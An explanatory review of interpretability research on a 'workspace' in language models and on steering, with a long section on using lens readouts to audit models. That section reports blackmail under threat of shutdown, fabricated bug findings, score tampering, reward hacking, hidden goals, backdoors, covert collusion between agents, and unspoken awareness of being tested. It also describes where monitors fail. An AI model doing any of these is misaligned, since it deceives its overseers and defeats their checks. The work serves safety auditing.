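| Coin flip N | Encrypted bit | Secret bit Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Knowing only the coin flip leaves the secret bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so does knowing only the encrypted bit. Knowing both reveals it. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses an example of this kind, in which the two sources provide one bit of synergistic information. If both sources were plain copies of Z, either would be enough, and the bit would be redundant. In general,

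total information = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic

For the encrypted bit this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1, and for the two copies it is 1 = 1 + 0 + 0 + 0.

In most of the models, the sources were pairs of attention heads. The researchers had each model write 100-token responses to a range of prompts and recorded the size of every head's output at each token. They then measured how much synergy and redundancy persisted from one token to the next. Synergy was highest relative to redundancy in the middle layers of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, while redundancy dominated the early and late layers. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern when the researchers compared its experts, the specialized blocks it switches between. The pattern was absent at the start of Pythia-1B's training and emerged gradually.

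To test whether the synergistic core matters, the researchers disabled components in order of synergy. This changed next-token predictions more than disabling components in random order. They also added noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads, which reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of math problems, more than adding noise to random heads. Adding noise to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least.

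This may explain why models often keep much of their performance after losing middle layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies used tasks that need little integration. However, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) goes too far in calling the core causally necessary for abilities that require integration. Adding noise lowered math accuracy, but that alone doesn't show that the core matters less for simpler tasks. Adding the same noise during a task such as sentiment classification would test this.

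The controls also leave open whether the damage depends on the heads' depth rather than their synergy, because the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers while the random heads come from the whole model. Anthropic avoided this problem by comparing its broadcast heads with random heads from the same layers.

Synergy also differs from integration in the sense of forming "spider" and later using it to produce "8". The synergy measurement reduces each head's output to a single number and tracks that number across generated tokens, whereas "spider" is an intermediate result within one forward pass. In most of the models, the measurement also leaves out the feed-forward blocks. The synergistic core and the workspace are both in the middle layers, but that is weak evidence that they are the same thing. The case would be much stronger if the broadcast heads were unusually synergistic in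 the same model.

### Would next-token training produce this anyway?

One deflationary explanation is that models compute with word-like directions simply because they learn to predict words. Nanda describes how this might happen. Many parts of a network need to use the same direction for "basketball", but it doesn't matter which direction that is. Each training update reinforces a somewhat arbitrary direction. If these directions all lean slightly toward the one that makes the model output "basketball", that shared lean adds up over many updates, while the rest mostly cancels out.

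With enough updates, the shared direction would point almost entirely toward the word even if each update leaned only slightly that way. Suppose each update has length 1 and a component of 0.1 toward the word's output direction, with the rest pointing at random. After 100 updates, the components toward the word add up to 10, and the random parts add up to about √100, which is also 10. After 10,000 updates, the totals are 1,000 and about 100.

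A more skeptical version of this explanation is that the workspace is a buffer for words the model may soon output. Yan and colleagues partly support this by showing that the lens can be understood as an average over anticipated outputs. A buffer would explain why a planned rhyme is readable before it appears, but not why replacing the rhyme also changes the word before it, or why replacing the unspoken word "spider" changes the number of legs in the model's answer. The model must be using these words as well as preparing to say them.

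GPT-2 was also trained to predict the next token, and its bridges were often readable, but swapping them had no effect. Next-token training may therefore explain why the directions resemble words without guaranteeing that the model reasons with them.

### Does the lens find what it was built to find?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* that the workspace is little more than a measure of reportability. The lens selects activity by its effect on what the model may say, so naturally this activity affects reports. He thinks reasoning and flexible use normally accompany reportability, so finding them adds little support for a workspace. If a theory defines consciousness as reportable information and researchers also use reports to detect consciousness, the theory's predictions and the evidence can never conflict.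 Hoel calls this "strict dependency" and considers such a theory unfalsifiable.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives some mathematical support to the concern about the method. It shows that the lens favors directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. In open models, these directions were more consistent than random ones on text the researchers hadn't used to build the lens. The effects are real, but the lens selects partly for broad and lasting influence, so finding that influence can't count as an independent discovery.

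Anthropic replies that the researchers searched for only one property, reportability, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes finding the other properties as surprising. The better evidence comes from the experiments on arithmetic and two-step questions in which the researchers located concepts by averaging activity over prompts. They didn't use the lens to choose those representations, so how the lens was built can't fully explain the results.

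The results from the small Qwen3 models also count against the idea that reasoning simply accompanies reportability. Swapping a bridge often changed the models' answers, but they almost never reported such content. This evidence is only suggestive, because each model was tested on just 14 prompts.

Hoel also points out that the logit lens finds much of the same structure. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) confirms that the J-lens and the logit lens can give similar results. It looked for prompts on which the open model Minerva-7B suppressed something it knew. In the workspace layers, the J-lens found 25 such prompts, including all 21 that the logit lens found. In the early layers, each lens found some prompts that the other missed, which the study treats as noise. Agreement between the two lenses isn't independent confirmation, though, because both translate activity into output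 words.

The vocabulary also affects what a lens can find. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean", and Nanda's team found them in the readout when the model processed ambiguous text, such as the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Normally the model recognized the pun, but when the researchers steered it away from these tokens, it praised the egg's nutritional value. The finding is preliminary because the team chose the examples by hand and ablating the tokens had little effect. Still, an English model might represent the same idea but have no single token that the lens could use to show it.

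### Is "workspace" the right word?

Hoel also objects that Anthropic had to drop much of global workspace theory to apply it to Claude. The theory describes a brain with separate specialized modules and signals that circulate between regions. Language models have no clearly separate modules, and in ordinary ones information moves through the layers only once per token. Anthropic acknowledges both differences and claims only that Claude has many of the workspace's functions.

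Dehaene and colleagues, who helped develop the theory, are more willing to accept the term. They agree that autonomous recurrent activity is largely absent and note that the same units carry workspace content and everything else, whereas they expect the brain to use specialized neurons. But they consider such implementation details largely irrelevant to whether a machine can have conscious processing in their functional sense. They and Hoel therefore disagree partly about whether function or mechanism defines a workspace, which more experiments on Claude can't settle.

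They do want better evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The experiment with mixtures of two countries suggests something similar in Claude. A stronger test would be to show a model an image at gradually increasing contrast and check whether a concept enters the workspace suddenly while activity in earlier layers rises smoothly.

In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, Tait proposes a more modest name, "working memory." In this account, the model's layers do the processing, while the workspace keeps information stable as it passes from one layer to the next. The name fits the two-step results well, since a model needs to retain "spider" only until it has looked up the number of legs. It also implies less about consciousness. But it doesn't capture the finding that many parts of the model respond unusually strongly to the workspace's content,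 which is the main reason for comparing the workspace to a broadcast.

The objection with the most practical consequences is about where the workspace begins and ends. Hoel notes that Anthropic's three distinct bands of layers come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that someone who applied the published method to several open models found no comparably sharp structure. Hoel treats this analysis cautiously because it isn't an exact replication. But Nanda's team also found more bands and less distinct ones, and Anthropic reports that the transitions are more gradual in some other models and that sampling only some layers exaggerates their sharpness. The range of 38% to 92% therefore can't be assumed to apply to another model. Before treating a failed swap as a bypass, researchers would need to show that a swap in the same layers can change the answer to a different question.

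## Monitoring: what reading the workspace catches and what it can miss

A language model can internally represent a situation as possibly staged, or a plan to fake a result, without writing anything about it. An auditor who reads only the model's text would miss this, so Anthropic used the J-lens in safety audits of several Claude models and of models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

### A blackmail test that the model recognized

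In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed the executive, but according to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 never does.

The lens showed the model's assessment developing before it had written anything. "Leverage" and "scandal" appeared as it read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared as it read the early part of the prompt, which suggests the model had recognized the scenario as artificial.

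To test whether this recognition affected the model's behavior, the researchers ablated the lens vectors for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", at every token throughout the workspace layers. They ran the model 30 times on each of six prompts.

| | Intact model | After the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning says the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

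The recognition was therefore only one of the reasons for the model's good behavior. After the ablation, the model still declined to blackmail in the large majority of runs, typically on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever the model's situation.

The drop from 71% to 3% is less informative than it looks, because removing the lens vector for "fictional" makes the model less likely to write "fictional" even if it still suspects a test. The attempts at blackmail are better evidence, because the ablation didn't target any words about blackmail. But the published results compare the ablated model only with the intact one. Ablating the lens vectors for 28 equally active but unrelated words would show whether any disturbance of this size makes blackmail more likely.

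The model made 0 attempts in 180 runs, which made it look safer than it would be if it believed the situation was real. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said that it was in a test.

### Fabrication and other misconduct

The lens also detected misconduct in audits of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" at the verb "add", before it had written any word related to deception. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. "Manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values.

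Other cases are harder to interpret. When a calculator tool returned a wrong result, the model silently replaced it with the correct one, and "hiding" and "secret" appeared in the readout. But the instructions had described tool calls as private, and "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned its result, so the word may have reflected the instructions more than any plan to deceive the user.

A judgment can also appear in the readout while the model is still reading. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, "unsafe" and "WARNING" appeared partway through the message. With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, the readout contained "safe". The corresponding base model's readout contained only words such as "pain" and "feels" at that point, so post-training seems to determine how early a monitor can detect such a judgment.

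Researchers chose these cases by hand, so the cases don't show how often the lens would miss misconduct or raise a false alarm. For instance, the word "fake" could easily appear in an honest coding session, because programmers routinely create fake data to test their software.

Anthropic's researchers also tested whether an AI investigator could use the lens. They gave it the top 25 words at one layer for any token it chose, and asked it to judge 18 claims about six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, it did about as well as an investigator using a natural-language autoencoder, which turns a model's activity into a written description but takes much more compute.

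The lens did worse when a claim required more detail than a list of words provides. In one transcript, the model had seen a program that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 42 when the user asked for an odd number. The lens showed "reward", but the investigator couldn't establish whether the model realized that its answer met a hidden goal. The lens scored 4.5 out of 10 on this transcript, and the autoencoder scored 10. However, the correct answers came from earlier work with the autoencoder, which gave that method an advantage.

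### Models with a trained-in fault

To test whether the lens can reveal a lasting tendency, researchers need a model with a known fault. One such model had learned reward hacking, or getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Its developers trained it first on invented documents about specific hacks, then on coding tasks where it could use them, and finally on conversations meant to make it safe.

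Anthropic's researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests. They forced each response to begin with "I" and looked for words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the lens's top ten. These words appeared often in all the versions trained on the documents and almost never in an ordinary model. On a request for a function to validate credit card numbers, the ordinary model's readout contained "code" and "request".

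The deceptive words were already common after training on the documents alone. Training on coding tasks made them more common, and safety training partly reduced them. A model trained only on documents about reward hacking therefore triggered the same warning as one that had hacked rewards during training. The words are evidence that training had changed the model, but not that it was about to cheat. They also appeared only on coding prompts, so an auditor who tested the model in ordinary conversation would have missed them.

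Another model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's responses during training, and to hide this goal from users. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. At the start of the model's responses, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a model without the hidden goal. The logit lens showed neither word on related or unrelated prompts, although the two lenses often agree on other tasks.

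The researchers knew to look for "reward" and "bias" in the readouts. An auditor who didn't might overlook them, because they appeared among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant". Comparing the model with its original version would make these words easier to notice.

Auditors also compare models to look for a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger in the prompt switches on. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a backdoor that was visible in the J-lens even when it didn't activate. Words related to the trigger stayed prominent until the final layer, where the model switched to a harmless response. But the researchers had built the lens from the backdoor's training data, which an outside auditor probably wouldn't have.

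A backdoor may also have no effect on how a model processes ordinary text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* shows that comparing two models' activity or outputs on ordinary text can't find such a backdoor. Comparing their weights can help, because the weights differ even when the backdoor is inactive. The best weight-based method ranked a word naming the hidden behavior among its top ten words in 11 of 12 settings, but no method found every backdoor tested.

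### An objection that doesn't change the answer

A clear readout doesn't always predict what the model will do. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no obviously right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. When it clearly preferred one, they wrote the beginning of its answer to commit it to the other.

Immediately afterward, "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout. Yet in 88% of cases the model argued for the option it had not preferred. In 11% it ended its turn, and in the one remaining case it backtracked only to say that it had no preferences.

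The model nearly always corrected itself or stopped when the researchers committed it to a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, or to a choice that a person in the prompt would clearly oppose. It defended the error only 3% of the time. Words such as "false" and "although" appeared in all these situations. "BUT" was much stronger when the choice went against the model's own preference, so the sign of an objection was strongest where the model was least likely to correct itself.

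The model might have represented a real objection but continued because it had apparently already chosen an option. Or it might have been preparing to mention a drawback of that option without rejecting it. Swapping or ablating "BUT" would help test whether it affects the argument that follows.

Similarly, *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that when several AI agents discuss a question, those that give in to the majority can still represent the premise behind their original answer. In two Qwen models, the J-lens revealed this premise many layers before the logit lens did, but in a Llama model that had given in, neither lens revealed much of it before the last layers.

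### Measuring awareness of a test

Newer models may recognize tests more often while mentioning them less. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions of a test fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6.

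*EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses direct questions to the model because this method doesn't depend on what the model includes in its written reasoning. But the question itself can introduce a possibility the model hadn't considered, so the answer doesn't show what the model had noticed earlier.

Anthropic's researchers tried to measure awareness from the readout instead. Their score is

average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

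where the probabilities come from the J-lens and the averages also cover all the workspace layers. They tested it at the start of about 94,000 responses by Opus 4.6. The autoencoder method had flagged 198 of these as showing unspoken awareness of a test.

The score reached an AUC of 0.853 on the flagged responses and a sample of the others. AUC, also called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

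An AUC of 0.85 can still produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a threshold selects 80% of the flagged responses and 25% of the rest, which is plausible at this AUC. It would correctly select 158 responses and wrongly select about 23,000. Auditors could use such a score to choose which transcripts to examine, but not to determine whether a particular response involved awareness of a test.

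Other checks support the score as a rough measure. It fell on all eleven sets of prompts that the researchers had rewritten to look more like real use, although the drop was statistically significant on only eight. Twelve of sixteen evaluations also scored higher than real coding sessions. But the word "fictional" also becomes prominent when Claude plays a character, which would raise the score even without any suspicion of a test.

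For a more direct check, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training removed most mentions of evaluations from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model added the symbol to 5% of its answers by default and to 94% when told in its instructions that this was an evaluation. When told that it wasn't, the model added the symbol to fewer than 1% of its answers on every dataset.

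The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activity just before the model began to reason. They used linear probes, the J-lens, and activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about its activity. These are the median AUCs across four datasets:

| Method | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 0.66 |
| Best J-lens score | 0.72 |
| J-lens score with Anthropic's choice of words | 0.53 |
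| Best activation oracle | 0.63 |

The best J-lens score was 0.82 on real conversations but only 0.52 on prompts designed to make the model aware it was being tested. No method was reliable, and the scores depended heavily on the choice of words.

The lens could still work in the blackmail test, because recognizing an exam question and suspecting an ethical trap may involve different activity. The symbol mainly followed the exam-like format of a question, appearing in nearly all answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions. It was slightly less common on prompts where the original model had suspected that someone was testing its intentions.

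### Recognizing an attack and following it

The lens can reveal a suspicion that a model's text conceals. Claude Opus 4.5 once received false search results saying that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The readout contained "fake", "fraud" and "injection", as in prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. The suspicion was correct, but the model didn't tell the user about it. Instead, it ignored the results and reported invented research progress.

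But a model can recognize an attack and still follow it, or follow one without recognizing it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested this for the security company Operant AI. They used 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and compared the attacks with 1,000 harmless prompts. The table shows AUCs for three of the five monitors, separately for attacks that the model resisted and attacks that it followed:

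| Monitor | Qwen, resisted | Qwen, followed | Gemma, resisted | Gemma, followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using J-lens readouts | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| PIShield, a probe trained to detect injections | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Attention Tracker, which measures attention drawn away from the user's instruction | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

On Gemma, the J-lens classifier did little better than guessing on the attacks that mattered most. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious attack produces a strong representation of "injection", which also helps the model resist the attack. Attention Tracker instead measures whether the untrusted text is influencing the response.

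The successful attacks may also have differed in length or wording, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation, but other work also points to it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study called BASIS, in which a probe detected injections perfectly, but its AUC for predicting which ones would succeed was only 0.71. A probe trained on whether injections succeeded reached 0.95. What a monitor is trained to detect can therefore matter as much as which part of the model it reads.

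### Agents that coordinate in secret

AI agents that work together against their task may still send public messages that look innocent. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, looked for collusion in the workspace of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter open model that played every agent. Words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared in the readouts of 86 of 100 colluding agents before they replied, compared with 33 of 100 agents with honest instructions. Words related to remorse separated the groups best, appearing in the readouts of 51 colluding agents and 3 honest ones.

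A monitor that flagged every agent with such words would flag a third of the honest ones. Comparing agents within a run helps. In 35 of 50 runs with collusion, the two colluding agents shared one of these concepts that neither honest agent had. In the 50 honest runs, a pair of agents shared one that the other two lacked only 4 times.

The colluding agents had private instructions to collude, so their readouts may partly have repeated those instructions. A card-counting experiment provides stronger evidence. One agent used ordinary-looking remarks to tell another whether the count was negative, neutral or "hot". When the researchers swapped the lens vectors for "negative" and "hot" in the receiver, it read 57% of negative hands as hot, compared with 2% without the swap. Swapping the vectors for random words had no such effect. The receiver therefore used the workspace to decode a message that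 a person reading the conversation might miss.

Molinari and Bettineschi also built a detector that needs no labeled examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that two agents share more with each other than with the rest. They compared it with probes trained on labeled examples, averaging AUCs over four models:

| Scenarios | Workspace detector, no labels | Trained probes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the same role | 0.92 | 0.99 |
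| Covert signals in card counting | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Agents with different roles | 0.52 | 0.73 |

The workspace detector failed when agents had different roles, because honest agents may then share concepts too. For example, two reviewers may both think about errors that the writer hasn't considered. The detector also had only one observation per agent in these scenarios. It is most useful when the agents have similar jobs and nobody has labeled examples of the relevant kind of collusion.

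### Concepts that have no one-word name

The J-lens can show "blackmail" only as the fragment "black", because the word has more than one token. The template lens, which has vectors for whole words, is a partial solution. To build the vector for "blackmail", Claude writes short passages that would naturally continue with that word but stop just before it. The researchers average the model's activity at the end of these passages and calculate

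t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_word − μ)

where μ_word is the average for this word, μ is the average for all the words, and Σ describes how activity normally varies. The small number λ keeps the calculation stable.

The inverse reduces the influence of directions that usually vary a lot. Suppose the average for "blackmail" differs from the overall average by 10 in one dimension and by 2 in another, and the usual variances of those dimensions are 100 and 1. If the dimensions vary independently and λ is negligible, the result is (0.1, 2), and the smaller difference has more influence because it is more unusual for its dimension.

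The template lens read "blackmail" directly in the email test. In a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template lens's vector for "Tchaikovsky" with its vector for "Beethoven" changed the nationality the model gave from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names didn't work.

Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer. Certain words also appear in many of its readouts where they make no sense. Researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance, so a monitor can't use it to find a concept they left out.

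The oracle lens removes that last restriction by producing phrases. One model proposes a set of phrases, and another converts each phrase into a vector. Training rewards the first model for phrases whose vectors add up to approximately the original activity. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance in activity, after rescaling.

Phrases can show how concepts fit together. In the blackmail test, the oracle lens produced "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". A list containing "affair" and "leverage" would leave their relation unclear. At the time stamp of the email announcing the shutdown, the lens produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". But researchers have to train two extra models to use the lens, and most of the variance in the activity remains unexplained.

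Neither lens is reliable in the early layers. The J-lens produces mostly noise in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, so a monitor would miss a judgment that the model formed there and never carried into the workspace.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* shows that the lens favors consistent effects, so averaging could also hide directions that matter only in unusual situations. Suppose one direction makes a word more likely by 1 unit in every context, while another does so by 10 units in 1% of contexts and has no effect elsewhere. Their average effects are 1 and 0.1 units, even though the second direction has ten times the effect of the first in the contexts where it acts.

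### Could a harmful habit bypass the workspace?

Automatic tasks create the most serious possible blind spot. Claude can break lines at the right width without a character count appearing in its workspace, perhaps because training gave it a dedicated mechanism. Anthropic's researchers warn that a harmful behavior might become automatic in the same way after enough reinforcement. Partly for this reason, they "do not feel comfortable making the stronger claim" that monitoring the workspace is enough.

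**This is an inference from harmless tasks, and researchers have not shown a misaligned habit working outside the workspace.** The 2026 experiments with misbehaving models are relevant but don't settle the question. In the reward-hacking model, deceptive words became more common in the readout with more practice. One would expect them to become less common if practice had moved the behavior out of the workspace, but the training may have been too short for that move to happen.

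The model that marks evaluations with § looks more like a possible example. Its training rewarded the symbol and discouraged reasoning about it, and the J-lens predicted the symbol poorly. But Donnelly and colleagues may have used the lens to look for the wrong words, or applied it before the model had detected the evaluation. They also didn't remove workspace content to see whether the symbol still appeared, so their result can't show that the behavior bypassed the workspace.

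A direct test would follow one undesirable behavior through training. At each stage, researchers would measure how often the model does it, whether related concepts are readable with the lens, and whether ablating the workspace stops it. If the behavior stayed common while the ablation gradually lost its effect, the behavior would have become automatic. Researchers would also need to show that the same ablation still disrupted a flexible task in that model, because otherwise the lens might have stopped working.

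### Text, workspace and probes

Written reasoning, the workspace and probes cover different kinds of tasks, so a gap in one can sometimes be filled by another.

| What to monitor | Tasks it covers best | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Long problems that the model has to work through on the page | Suspicions, short chains and plans that the model doesn't write down |
| Workspace | Flexible reasoning with unspoken concepts, such as bridges and planned words | Automatic tasks, concepts without a short name, and activity in early layers |
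| Probes on the remaining activity | Automatic tasks, if researchers know which property to look for | Behavior that nobody anticipated or has labeled examples of |

Monitoring written reasoning is most useful when a problem needs more steps than the model can do in one forward pass, because the model then has to write some of them down. But GPT-6 Astra can combine four or five facts without writing anything, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning can miss a fairly complicated judgment.

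The text also doesn't always match what a model does. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, which examined 634 turns in which a probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47% of them, the model wrote that it had recognized the risk but then took no protective action. In another 31%, it didn't discuss the risk at all. Someone reading only the text would have overestimated the model's caution in the first group and missed the recognition in the second.

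Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behavior depends on whether it writes that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing such statements changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had little or no effect on open models' answers. Monitoring a model's text may therefore work well for some decisions and poorly for others, even when the model writes at length.

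Reading the workspace can reveal some of what the text leaves out, and it doesn't require labeled examples. Each readout takes little compute, just one matrix multiplication per layer. Anthropic nevertheless calls the J-lens "an imperfect tool". An auditor still has to decide which of its words matter, and a word such as "fake" can mean that the model is deceiving someone, has spotted a deception, or is writing test data.

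Trained probes do better when their training examples match the situation. They beat the workspace detector at finding colluding agents in familiar scenarios, but their scores fell sharply when the agents had different roles. Gupta and Tembey cite work showing that injection probes can learn to recognize a particular dataset instead of an attack, and then do much worse on data from elsewhere. A company that uses a probe in a product would therefore need to test it on text from new sources, not just on new examples from the same source.

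Probes for deception may have a more basic limit. Haralambiev (2026) argues that they have a blind spot because they assume a conflict between a model's real goals and its output. A probe trained to detect that conflict might miss a model that behaves badly without representing any such conflict.

None of these comparisons tests a probe only on activity outside the workspace. The probes for collusion, injections and awareness of a test can also use workspace content, so their scores don't show how much the rest of the activity adds. Such a test is possible, because in the earlier experiment on verb tense, a probe without its workspace part still detected the past tense. Training a probe for a harmful behavior in the same way would show whether it can detect anything a workspace monitor can't.

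## Steering and training: where interventions take hold

Any intermediate result that can be read can be useful for monitoring, but changing it affects a model's behavior only if the model uses it. This limits steering, in which researchers change a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector to the residual stream. Training changes the weights, so in principle it can change any computation, but its side effects are harder to predict.

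### One swap in sixteen questions

Anthropic's researchers tested whether different operations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 use the same concept. They wrote prompts about France that asked for its capital, its main language or its continent, then replaced "France" with "China" in the workspace. The same swap changed the answer to China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question.

The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each. Four concepts of each kind give 12 ordered pairs, so there were 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 trials:

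| Concepts | Swaps that produced the intended answer |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| All | 76 of 192 |

When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original answer, but the intended answer often appeared further down its ranking. The researchers took this to mean that the swap moved the model toward the intended answer, but too weakly. Doubling the swap's strength raised the number of successes to 101.

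A doubled swap is less natural, however, because it may leave amounts the model would never produce by itself. If the stream contains 2 units of "France" and 0.5 of "China", an ordinary swap leaves 0.5 of "France" and 2 of "China", while a doubled swap leaves −1 and 3.5.

A measure called workspace loading partly predicted which swaps would work. It is the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's lens vector, averaged over the positions where the concept appears and where the model answers. For a concept whose vector is (1, 0), a stream of (3, 4) gives a loading of 0.6. A stream of (0.3, 4) gives only about 0.07, so a swap has very little of the original concept to remove.

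A developer can measure loading on an ordinary run, before changing anything. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest, which matches the success rates. The low loading for number words could mean either that the model computes with small numbers outside its workspace or that it represents them in a form the lens doesn't detect.

In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swaps worked on the numbers Claude had computed but not on the 4 and the 17 from the prompt. The number words in the sixteen-question test also came from the prompt, so the model may handle them outside its workspace too. The distinction between supplied and computed numbers isn't strict, however. The 7 also came from the prompt, and swapping it made the matching answer considerably more likely, though not the model's first choice.

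### Changing a step or pushing an answer

A steering vector can make a model give the right answer without changing the step that normally leads to it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show this with a task in which a model follows a series of moves and writes down its state after each one. Part of the state depends on the order of the moves.

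The researchers changed the model's internal representation of part of the state but left the written state alone. If the model computes from the edited value, its next state should be the result of applying the next move to that value. This happened in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers chose a different next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had supplied a state for the model to compute from and not a ready-made answer.

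They then tested function vectors, a common form of steering. To build one, researchers average the output of selected attention heads while a model does a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They add this average to the model's activations as it processes a prompt with scrambled examples, such as "dog" paired with "gato", and check whether the model still does the task.

If the vector recreates the state that the model normally reaches, copying that state from a correct prompt should work too. The table compares both with the effect of copying the correct activity at the chosen layer and every later one, which counts as 100%:

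| Change at a single layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity from a correct prompt | 1% | −2% |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 1% | 2% |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as large as the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. It worked without restoring the model's normal activity at that layer. In Qwen, three other structured vectors of the same size worked at least as well, although a random one had much less effect. In Llama, only the vector for the right task had much effect.

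Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, and chose settings where steering worked well. The normal state could also be spread over several layers or positions. Still, their result is a reason to distrust interventions that work only at very high strength. The arithmetic swaps in Claude pass a stricter test, because the effect of inserting the same number depended on which intermediate result it replaced.

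Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that refusal steering vectors made by different methods used interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer. The vectors mainly changed what attention heads carried between positions, not which positions they attended to. Freezing the attention patterns reduced performance by only 8.83% across three model families.

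### The best layer depends on the goal

Researchers often steer at the middle layer by default. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes choosing the layer with the logit lens instead. For a set of prompts with known one-token answers, the measure is simply

readability at a layer = share of prompts whose correct answer ranks first in the logit lens

Across 24 sets of prompts and five models, a set's highest readability at any layer predicted how much steering could raise the probability of a chosen answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Steering worked well for continents and hardly at all for whether a number was odd or even.

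Readability also helped to find the layer where steering works. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, Billa tried to steer prompts about London toward Paris. Steering at layer 13 had no effect, but steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". A trained probe would have been little help in choosing a layer, because it could classify the concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing.

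However, the test counts steering as successful when it makes a particular word more likely, and the logit lens finds layers where activity already points toward words. The method therefore suits changing an answer, but it may choose a layer that is too late for changing an intermediate result. For example, if the model has already looked up how many legs a spider has, replacing "spider" with "ant" can't change that number.

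*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) found the opposite pattern for the broader goal of reproducing models' gains from reinforcement learning. A fixed, trained steering vector recovered most of the gain at lower and intermediate layers but much less near the output, although the late vectors had the clearest associations with particular words.

A plausible reason is that a fixed vector added at a late layer promotes much the same words whatever the problem, but when it is added earlier, later layers can adapt its effect to the problem. Consistent with this, late steering improved when its strength could vary with the input. Steering may therefore need a late layer to make the model say "Paris" and an earlier one to change how it solves problems.

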